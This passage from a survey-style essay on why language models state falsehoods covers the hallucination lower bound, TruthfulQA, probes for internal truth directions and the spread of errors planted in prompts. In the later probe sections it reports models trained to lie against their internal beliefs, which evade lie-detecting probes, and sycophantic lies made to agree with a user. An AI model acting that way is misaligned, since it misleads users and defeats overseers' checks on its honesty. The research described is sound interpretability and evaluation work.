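Coherence does not help with facts that nothing else implies. For example, a biographer who lost the date of a person's birthday could not infer it from other facts about them. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on how often a base model must get such facts wrong, even if its corpus contains no errors. They did this by comparing the task of writing statements with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

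Suppose there are V valid statements and E plausible errors. Half the items in the judging task are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the corpus, and half are errors, drawn with equal probability. The language model can serve as the judge if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E and rejects the others. Call its rate of misjudgment m, and call g the probability that the model writes an error when it generates text. Then

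g ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where δ is a calibration gap. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the corpus that those statements make up.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. In the first kind, the model accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the judging task, but the model writes each error it accepts with probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to g as to m.

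Second, the model may reject a valid statement. Let R be the share of the corpus made up of statements the model rejects. These rejections add R/2 to m, because valid statements are only half of the task. The model also writes statements below the threshold with a total probability of at least R − δ. At most V of these are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so together the valid ones have a probability of at most V/E. The remainder, at least R − δ − V/E, must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound. For example, when V/E is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, at least 27% of what a model writes is false if it misjudges 15% of items.

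Pre-training tends to make δ small. If the model assigned too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down or up would lower the loss, so the loss would not yet be at a minimum.

For birthdays, the bound depends on people whose dates never appear in the corpus. The model would have been the same whichever day such a person was born, so on average it can judge whether a date is that person's birthday no better than a coin toss. This makes m one half and 2m equal to 1, so nearly every birthday the model gives for these people will be wrong.

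A method associated with Alan Turing uses the share of statements in a corpus that occur only once to estimate how often a question will concern someone the corpus doesn't mention. Suppose a corpus has ten birthday statements: six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie, and one each about two obscure people. Two of the ten occur once, so the estimated chance that the next birthday statement is about someone new is 20%. The model may well memorise the two obscure birthdays, but they matter here because they indicate how many others are missing.

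Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With s as the share that appears once and N as the number of training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

g ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. If s is 0.20 and δ is 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million, so the rule of thumb holds only with a great deal of data. They also prove that some training procedure can achieve an error rate close to s, so the bound could not be much higher.

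An uncalibrated model can avoid the bound. For example, a program could take its answers from a database and a calculator and output "I don't know" to everything else. Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to say "I don't know", although Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this by giving no credit for it.

The bound also applies to facts that follow a pattern the model cannot represent. An old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If the choices are "her mind" and "his mind" and both openings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. Better models avoid errors of this kind.

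### Popular falsehoods

Improving a model's predictions can also make it less truthful, if the text it predicts repeats a common mistake. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the training text. GPT-3's answer of "14812" to 1241 × 123 was a different kind of error, because the model had failed to learn multiplication and a better predictor would do better. But when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck, repeating what many people write.

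TruthfulQA has 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would answer falsely. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of them truthfully, while a human participant who could use the internet answered 94% truthfully. A response of "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's.

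Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues checked whether the form of the questions was the cause by changing one to three words in each to make it an ordinary trivia or common-sense question. Larger models did better on these versions. The researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, which probably lowered its score. But they had not filtered the questions against the other family, and its larger models also did worse.

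That trend has since ended. Evans, Chua and Lin reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) that scores now seemed to rise with size even among base models. The strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably performed close to human level. Chat models scored well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that a substantial part of the progress came from fine-tuning. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the answers in training.

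Another weakness of the multiple-choice versions of the test is that the wording gives away some of the right answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues therefore replaced that version with a choice between one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that six features of the wording, such as length and the number of negations, still identified the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful clue, partly because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

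Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that were easiest to answer from superficial clues, leaving 476 of 790. On the remaining pairs, the six features predicted the correct answer 52.2% of the time, little better than guessing, while 14 language models kept nearly the same ranking. Superficial clues therefore probably don't explain most of the differences between those models, but they make a high score on the full test weaker evidence of truthfulness.

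Current models can still answer wrongly because of a familiar association. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. In one illustration, the candidates are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity may lead a model to answer Einstein. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of these errors despite giving the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

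In a second test, of 500 everyday choices, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a related example, many models recommend walking rather than driving to a car wash 50 metres away, which leaves the car at home. Hu and colleagues attribute such mistakes to associations that are frequent in the training text. Their evidence for this cause is indirect because it rests on a mathematical model of how frequency affects answers. But the separate questions show that missing knowledge cannot explain all the errors.

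### Where truths may not fit together

Amodei's argument also assumes that the truths about a subject form a system. Queloz accepts this for geography and, at least within each discipline, for science, but doubts it for ethics and politics. The doubt comes from value pluralism, the view that there are several distinct values, which can conflict and have no common unit for weighing them.

If a corpus contains both "Paris is west of Prague" and "Paris is east of Prague", one of the statements is wrong, and a model could in principle use other facts about Europe to work out which. When someone is deciding whether to lie to protect a friend's feelings, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favour. On the pluralist view, this conflict does not show that either consideration is mistaken. Someone who decides to lie may reasonably regret the dishonesty, because honesty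 still matters. A model that dropped one of the two considerations for the sake of consistency would lose something true.

Utilitarians would reject the premise, because they hold that a single value, such as the satisfaction of people's preferences, ultimately settles every such case. A pluralist could also point out that "honesty counts against the lie" and "kindness counts for it" do not contradict each other, so moral truths may still be consistent. The objection is stronger when it concerns coherence. If no general rule ranks honesty against kindness, a model may not be able to infer from one situation which matters more in another, and gaps in its training text will be harder to fill.

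Training on explicit examples of conflict does not remove this difficulty. Kaleido, a model Queloz discusses, lists the values bearing on a situation and estimates whether each supports or opposes an action. Such a list can remind people of considerations they had missed. But Queloz thinks that if moral truths do not form a system, Kaleido is no better than other models at using some of them to correct or complete the rest.

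## How models represent whether a statement is true

A model that repeats a popular falsehood may still contain information that the claim is false. Researchers look for this information in the model's activations, and in many models they have found a "truth direction" along which the activations for true and false statements separate. This direction could provide an internal estimate of whether a statement is true that does not depend on the model's answers. But pre-training does not label statements as true or false, so it is unclear why a model would develop such a direction, or whether the direction represents truth.

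### Finding and using a truth direction

Researchers start with labelled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Paris is in Australia" (false). They run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer, or stage of the network's computation. They usually record the activations at the last token, because the network has processed the whole sentence only at that point. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement.

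They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the formula

p(true) = σ(w · h)

where h is the list of activations after subtracting their averages, w is the list of weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The finished list w is the truth direction at that layer.

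A simpler method, the mass-mean probe, finds a direction by subtracting the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. If a layer had only two activations, averaging (4, 2) for true statements and (2, 3) for false ones, the direction would be (2, −1). Multiplying each average by these two weights and adding the results gives 6 for true statements and 1 for false ones, so the halfway point of 3.5 can serve as the boundary. A new statement with activations (3.5, 2) scores 5 and is classified as true. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports reasonable accuracy for this method and somewhat better results for trained linear probes, with accuracy highest in the middle layers.

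Researchers can also use the direction to change a model's answers. In a technique called steering, they add a multiple of it to the activations at one layer, and the later layers compute from the result. In the example, adding (2, −1) turns the average false activation into the average true one. If steering makes correct answers more probable, the direction has some influence on what the model writes. A probe's accuracy cannot show this, because a network may contain information it never uses.

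Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions carry over from one subject to another, but their probes may have picked up some feature of the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a classifier that had only the words of each statement. After training on statements about cities and their negations, this classifier got 50% right on negated statements about Spanish-English translation, no better than chance, while the probes on two Llama 2 models got 96% and 99% right. The probes did poorly, however, when trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on "smaller than" statements. The probe on the smaller Llama model got 7% right, and the probe on the larger one got 55%. The wording classifier got every one of these statements wrong, presumably because a large first number suggests truth in the training set and falsehood in the test set.

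### Why predicting text could produce one

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that models learn to separate true from false because it helps them predict what comes next. The paper's Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to go on to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second.

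They calculate the benefit for an artificial corpus in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. A truthful text might be "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In an untruthful text, both attributes are chosen at random, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo". Let ρ be the share of truthful texts and N the number of possible attributes, and suppose N is large.

Consider a model that has memorised every capital but ignores whether the text is truthful. After "Japan", its best prediction is to give Tokyo a probability of about ρ and every other city (1 − ρ)/N. Its loss is −log₂ ρ in truthful texts and log₂ N − log₂(1 − ρ) in untruthful ones. A model that has inferred the kind of text from the first pair has a loss of 0 in truthful texts, where it is certain of Tokyo, and log₂ N in untruthful ones, where it can only guess. Weighting each difference by how often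 it occurs gives the average saving:

saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ. It is 1 bit when half the texts are truthful, 0.47 bits when 90% are and 0.08 bits when 99% are. At 100%, the gain is zero because every text is truthful.

### Memorising facts, then separating true from false

Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. Ravfogel and colleagues studied one with a single layer to see how a network could compute whether a statement is true. In the simplest version, the layer averages contributions from the tokens so far, and a normalisation step rescales the result to a fixed length.

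After training, the token "France" adds a component for its memorised capital, Paris, and subtracts one for France. Capital tokens do the reverse, so "Paris" adds a component for France and subtracts one for Paris. In "France Paris", the four contributions cancel. In "France Lima", the network adds components for Paris and Peru and subtracts those for France and Lima, so nothing cancels. If every component has size 1, the squared length of the sum is 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false one.

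Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. After a true first pair, little of that pair remains in the vector, so rescaling to a fixed length enlarges the component for Tokyo that "Japan" has just added. After a false pair, what remains takes up much of the fixed length and Paris scores as high as Tokyo, so the prediction is less certain. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in this network a linear probe at the first attribute can separate true from false pairs only because of the normalisation step.

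They then trained all parts of a one-layer network on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of the texts truthful. Within about 1,000 training steps, the network had memorised the facts, and it gave the memorised attribute a probability near 1 even in untruthful texts, where that attribute was usually wrong. The truth direction appeared suddenly after about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million examples, and the probability of the memorised attribute in untruthful texts began to fall at around the same time. The direction emerged later when untruthful texts were rarer. It still appeared when they made up only 0.1% of the corpus, but not when there were none.

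The same two phases occurred when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers of up to nine layers on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where people work. They built the co-occurrence into this corpus by pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. The experiment shows that clustering can produce a truth direction. Because they trained each model on only one type of fact, it doesn't show that clustering produces a single direction for many types of fact, like the one Marks and Tegmark found in large models.

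### The test on Llama-3-8B

Commercial models learn from corpora that are not arranged in this way, so Ravfogel and colleagues looked for signs of the same behaviour in Llama-3-8B. They had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks, after either two true or two false sentences of the same type. Across 128 sets, the average loss on the correct word was 1.52 higher after false sentences than after true ones, which corresponds to a 4.55-fold fall in the word's probability.

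A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. Ravfogel and colleagues then steered the model by adding three times the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences, partly reversing the drop those sentences had caused.

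The hypothesis predicts the fall in probability, but a model could also treat the two sentences that assign people the wrong language as examples of a task, and learn to name a wrong language without representing anything as false. The steering result is better evidence that a truth direction is involved, but the researchers tested the direction only on the type of sentence they had derived it from.

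### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

The hypothesis is about ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues supported it with *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels more than 112,000 mentions of events. They used the 71,274 mentions in the training portion that were labelled "certain", of which 2.09% were certainly false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certainly false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice that.

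However, these labels record whether an event happened according to the article, not whether the article's statements are true. Li and colleagues told annotators to judge each event "based solely on the provided text". In "The ministry did not close the border", the closing is labeled a certainly false event, although the sentence may be true. If an article falsely reported that the ministry had closed the border, the closing would be labeled certainly true. The figures therefore show that articles which describe one event as not having happened tend to describe others that way. They provide little evidence about whether false assertions cluster.

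The hypothesis may still be right, since some websites publish many conspiracy theories and careful reference works contain few errors, but these labels can't confirm it. A proper test would check the assertions in a sample of documents against independent evidence and count how often errors occur together.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

An earlier theory also starts from differences between sources. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models group the writers in their training data into personas, which are clusters of sources that share features. For example, the BBC and the *New York Times* share many beliefs and a formal style, so a model could learn to treat them as one type of writer. When the model detects that type in a prompt, it would continue in the same way, even on subjects that only some of those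 sources cover in its training data.

Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, a fine-tuned Llama model, questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Before the model had written anything, a linear probe on its activations for the question could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's weighted F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%. Joshi and colleagues think the probe probably picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

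Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% afterwards. Training on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 10%. Since the questions concern unrelated facts, they conclude that the training switched the model to a different persona. But the clues in TruthfulQA's wording may explain part of the change. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, while training on untruthful answers cut it to 31%.

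A further experiment used small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation began with a token for its writer, and each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one corpus, some writers were reliable on all operators and others were unreliable on all of them. In the other, each writer was reliable on a different selection. The models then completed equations in which a writer who had been right about three operators used a fourth for the first time. Models trained on the first corpus, which had a consistent group of reliable writers, favoured the true meaning. Those trained on the second favoured the false meaning, apparently because the most similar writer in that corpus had been wrong about the fourth operator.

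Probes on the model trained on the first corpus could recover both the true and the false answer before it wrote an answer, regardless of which kind of writer the equation named. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then selects the one that suits the writer. If large models do the same, fine-tuning for truthfulness would only need to change the selection. But these models were given the writer's identity as a token, whereas large models have to infer it from the text.

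The persona hypothesis and the co-occurrence hypothesis are compatible, but they involve different clues to truthfulness. A model can recognise a persona by its style, so it might represent a fluent, formal falsehood as truthful. The artificial corpus of Ravfogel and colleagues contains no stylistic clues. The network can recognise an untruthful text only by comparing the first attribute with the one it has memorised, so it has to learn the facts first. Krestnikov's models, which showed no preference for truth over a coherent error, had neither kind of clue to which solution was correct.

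### Objections to probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer, on a set of scientific statements they had not seen. When the researchers negated such statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to 53% to 60%.

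They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, and requires only that the two probabilities add up to about 1 and that neither is close to one half. The probes met these requirements but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Most had learned to detect the word "not", and detecting it also gives opposite results for the two statements in a pair.

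A probe with a perfect score may still be detecting something other than truth. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear, and most of those are also widely believed. "True", "commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online" therefore apply to almost the same statements in the labelled set. Consistency does not remove the ambiguity, because the probabilities that a statement is and is not "true and commonly believed" also sum to 1.

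Levinstein and Herrmann add that a representation counts as a network's belief only if the network uses it. They compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes. Steering experiments address this objection by testing whether the direction affects the output.

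Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, name three assumptions behind most probes that they consider mistaken:

- Truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one line.
- The researchers' labels match what the model has learned.
- The last token contains all the relevant information.

To test the first two, they added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for judging true or false. Across 16 models, ordinary probes often confidently classified such statements as one or the other. A probe with a third category, "neither", did better, and its directions for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites.

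They also steered each model with several kinds of probe. The mass-mean direction, the kind Ravfogel and colleagues used on Llama, had the weakest specific effect on correct answers, at 0.155 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.439 for their own probe. These results support the view that activations contain usable information about truth, and suggest that the mass-mean direction, the simplest method, captures only part of it.

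### Replies and newer results

Some probes fail to generalise because they are trained on the wrong layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes in layers 4 to 10 of 32 misclassified nearly all negated statements, but those in the middle layers classified them well. The model seems to represent whether a sentence contains "not" in earlier layers than it represents truth independently of negation. The choice of layer does not fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they probed the last layers of their model. The cause may have been the model itself, the training statements or their more complex probes.

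Poulis and colleagues also found that probes often worked poorly on statements unlike those they were trained on. They measured the probability that a probe scores a true statement above a false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. A probe trained on statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities, scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the five-city lists themselves reached 0.82, so the information was there, but in a different direction. Probes trained on sums with one operation also worked much less well on sums with two or three. Asking the model whether a statement was correct changed the direction too. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles.

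*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) argues that such results do not rule out a general truth direction, since a probe trained on one type of statement may fail to find it. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But they scored about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its first answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. The paper concludes that general and specialised truth directions coexist.

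However, steering along the general direction did not make answers more accurate. In a smaller Llama model, it slightly reduced the advantage of correct answers over wrong ones, while steering along most specialised directions slightly increased it. One proposed explanation is that the general direction is a blend of specialised directions, and only the specialised ones affect the output. This fits the earlier Llama-3-8B experiment, in which the direction that helped came from a single type of fact.

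Detecting a model that says the opposite of what it represents as true is the clearest practical test of probes, because estimates based on the model's answers fail in this case. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to lie in this way and used their written reasoning to check what they believed. Probes detected lies fairly well when ordinary models were prompted to lie, and did better on more capable models, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. Another AI model that read the trained models' written reasoning still achieved 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there.

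### Truth or what the corpus mostly says

A truth direction might mark agreement with the majority of the corpus. Ravfogel and colleagues use an artificial corpus in which the "true" attribute is defined as the one that most often follows a subject. If most texts gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same network would memorise Sydney and treat "Canberra" as a sign of an untruthful text. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the "truth" in pre-trained models as consistency with most examples in the training data.

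The truth direction appears to depend on what a model has learned. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that among small models, the more facts a model cannot produce, the less a single direction captures of what a full linear probe can find. This is expected if the direction reflects the model's own information. But that information comes from the training corpus, so the result is equally compatible with the direction reflecting the majority view in the corpus.

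Statements that sound false but are true are a better test. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models labelled examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, followed by common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. They repeated the test on versions of each model saved at different points in pre-training. The models switched abruptly back and forth between judging by what is true and by what sounds true, while their accuracy on ordinary tests remained stable. Larger models did better but still switched on harder tasks.

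Wen and colleagues tested answers without using probes, so they do not show whether a truth direction switches as well. A model might also answer correctly about the length of Mercury's day by repeating what most of its sources say, since most people who write about it may get it right. To separate truth from the majority view, researchers would need statements about which most of the corpus is wrong and which the model could correct from other things it has learned.

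## How errors in the prompt affect later answers

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and Toronto is the capital of Canada, then asks a model for the capital of Brazil. The model could continue the pattern of errors and answer "Rio de Janeiro". It could also ignore the errors and answer "Brasília", or answer "Brasília" and correct the user about the other two capitals.

A model might respond to factual errors in the prompt by making new errors, repeating the old ones, ignoring them or correcting them, and each response would show a different kind of sensitivity to false context. If a model names Brazil's capital as "Brasília" after two correct capitals and "Rio de Janeiro" after two wrong ones, the falsity of the earlier statements has changed its answer. Repeating an earlier claim that Australia's capital is "Sydney" is weaker evidence, because a model that copied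 whatever was in the prompt would do the same. A model that ignores the errors may track the facts about Brazil, but its answer doesn't depend on whether the context is true. To correct an error, a model must produce output that depends on both the context and the facts. Researchers still need to compare its responses to true and false context, because a model that objected to everything would object to the false statements too.

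### Continuing in kind

Ding, Kumar and colleagues looked for this pattern in code. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023), they took 100,000 Python functions from public code, removed the body of each, and had CodeGen models write it from the preceding part of the file. An automatic checker listed the errors in the original code and those the models added.

The 2-billion-parameter model used an undefined name in 26.3% of its completions when the preceding code had the same type of error and in about 3.4% when it did not, a ratio of 7.8. The ratio was highest, at 215.5, for a formatting error in which the code marks a piece of text as containing a variable but leaves the variable out. The model made this error in 20.6% of completions after code that contained it and in about 0.1% after code that did not.

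These figures are correlations, because the researchers did not insert the errors themselves. A file with one undefined name may differ from other files in ways that make a second undefined name likely, for instance if its author relies on definitions stored elsewhere. Depending on the type of error, 65% to 99% of the model's errors occurred when the context had no error of that type. Some of the errors, such as creating a variable and never using it, are bad practice but don't stop a program from working.

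In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) began each conversation with ten questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. They filled in the answers at random, so some conversations started out mostly truthful and others mostly untruthful, and then scored the model's own answers to further questions. They call truthfulness "stationary" if its distribution stays the same through a conversation, and "reflective" if the model's expected score matches that of the earlier answers.

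With ten earlier answers in the prompt, average truthfulness barely changed for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or the older davinci model, but the answers became less consistent. An average can hide this because two conversations that score 7 and 7 out of 10 have the same average as two that score 4 and 10. With longer untruthful contexts, GPT-4's answers became untruthful too, while the other models' did not. Ward and colleagues suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern.

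GPT-4 was answering new questions, so copying the earlier answers cannot explain the change. The model may have learned from the context to choose answers that sound like popular misconceptions, without representing them as false. The same doubt applies to the test in which two false sentences made Llama-3-8B less likely to produce a correct word.

### Repeating a mistake

False context lowers accuracy more when it contains a wrong answer to the question being asked. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43 problems about geometric shapes. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the conversation showed that the assistant had already answered the same question wrongly, and nobody had pointed out the mistake. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% after a user's suggestion and 37% after the assistant's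 mistakes.

On programming problems, the falls were 45% and 36%. Each model had failed these problems on its first attempt, so the figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary requests. Training on human approval can make models agree with users, but this alone does not explain why mistakes attributed to the assistant did nearly as much damage.

Further tests on seven smaller models suggest that much of the effect is copying. Nam and colleagues used difficult science questions with four options and planted one of the three wrong options, chosen at random, in earlier turns. If the planted option had no influence, about a third of the models' wrong answers should have matched it. Depending on the model, 45% to 87% matched after two turns with the mistake, and 75% to 99% matched after ten. The models also converged on correct answers when those appeared in the context, as one would expect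 if they were repeating text regardless of its truth.

A model's accuracy on a question without false context correlated only weakly with its accuracy after a planted mistake. A model that answers correctly in a fresh conversation may therefore answer incorrectly in one that already contains a wrong answer.

Nam and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by training small models on conversations with planted mistakes and rewarding them for answering correctly anyway. Compared with the same training without planted mistakes, this raised accuracy by 43% when the mistakes were the assistant's and 60% when they were the user's. But the models did not reliably get better at fixing their own wrong answers over several attempts. They had learned to ignore planted errors, which does not require identifying what is wrong with them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language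 Models* (2025) also reports that training on planted errors failed to teach self-correction, even when the errors were varied and plausible.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

A model's own first mistake may also lead to others in the same answer. For example, a model that names the wrong winner of a prize may go on to describe that person's career and the work that earned it. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether correcting the first mistake would prevent the later ones. They asked three fine-tuned models 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions mostly about obscure subjects. In 111 of the answers, the model stated a wrong fact and then made further claims based on it.

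The researchers replaced the first wrong fact in each of these answers with the correct one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The new continuations were about as long as the old ones, so shorter answers don't explain the drop. The models had not corrected themselves in any of the original answers.

Two further tests count against the explanation that the models had the right information but an early wrong word committed them to a false story. When asked the question again on its own, the models gave the right answer for only 2 of the 111 items. Replacing the first wrong fact with a different wrong fact also worked about as well as replacing it with the correct one. Among the 97 items where the model continued in both cases, 54.6% of answers had no later errors after the correct fact, compared with 60.8% after the new wrong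 one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The models' later claims therefore depended on which fact was in the text, but not detectably on whether it was true. Part of the improvement may also come from the researchers' choice to keep only answers in which a wrong fact had led to further claims. With those answers, almost any change to the text might have lowered the number of errors. The result may be different for questions that models can answer, because a model without information about a subject has no basis for treating true and false statements about it differently.

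### Recovering from errors in written reasoning

Models are better at overcoming errors when they can work out the right answer from the question. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) collected school mathematics problems that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had solved correctly with written reasoning. They changed one important number in the reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the same model finish the solution. Using the wrong number would have led to a wrong final answer, so a correct answer meant the model had recovered.

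On GSM8K, one of the researchers' four problem sets, GPT-4 recovered in 79% of cases when they added 1 to the correct number, Claude in 68% and Llama in 32%. When they added 101, the rates rose to 98%, 90% and 79%, presumably because larger errors are easier to detect.

Recovery also depended on the evidence in the text. In a separate test on GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered 95% of the time when the correct number appeared earlier in the problem or the reasoning, and 79% when the error was in a newly calculated number. If the wrong result appeared twice, recovery fell to 26%. Repetition does not make a calculation more likely to be right, but its effect here was similar to that of the repeated mistakes in Nam and colleagues' experiments.

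A correct final answer does not show whether the model corrected the error or ignored it. Suppose the altered reasoning gives 3 × 12 as 37, and the next step is to subtract 2. The model might redo the multiplication and get 36, which corrects the error visibly. If it writes only "this leaves 34", it has recovered silently, since 34 follows from 36 but not from 37.

After small errors on GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered visibly in 51% of all cases and silently in 28%. Claude recovered visibly in under 3% and silently in 65%, so its solutions often contained a wrong number followed by the right final answer, without showing how the error was corrected.

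*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts continuations in a similar way, into silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. Models corrected the planted error in 27% of continuations. When the final answer was wrong, words and numbers found only in the planted error were more likely to reappear in the continuation, so the models had probably used the error rather than made an unrelated mistake.

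### When correcting is the wrong response

Sometimes a false statement in the prompt needs no correction. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" Models could answer yes, no or undeterminable, and "yes" counted as correct whether or not X was true. The statements came from a set of 1,000, half factual and half altered to be false.

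When asked about a user's belief that X, models often answered as if the question were whether X was true. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that GPT-4o was right about 98.2% of true beliefs and 64.4% of false ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% on true beliefs to 14.4% on false ones. The published study covered 24 models, and according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), those released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X", the reduction was only 1.6%. The models could evidently separate a belief from its truth, but often did not when the belief was the user's.

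People seldom ask others what they themselves believe, so a model might reasonably take the question as a request to check whether the belief is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) found evidence of this confusion in ten models with publicly available weights. The researchers used another model to sort the ten models' written reasoning by strategy. When the belief was false, reasoning that checked the facts led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for other reasoning.

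Results with different verbs support the same explanation. With "I vaguely remember that X", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher when X was true. With "I seriously doubt that X", it was 14 points higher when X was false. A model that checks the facts would tend to answer "no" when asked whether the user doubts something true, so the gap should reverse with "doubt".

The answers in these experiments depended on whether the user's belief was true, when the question was whether the user held it. Suppose a user sincerely writes "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the model is asked whether the user believes this. The correct answer is "yes". A model that answers "no" because the capital is Canberra makes this mistake.

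### When a document changes what a word means

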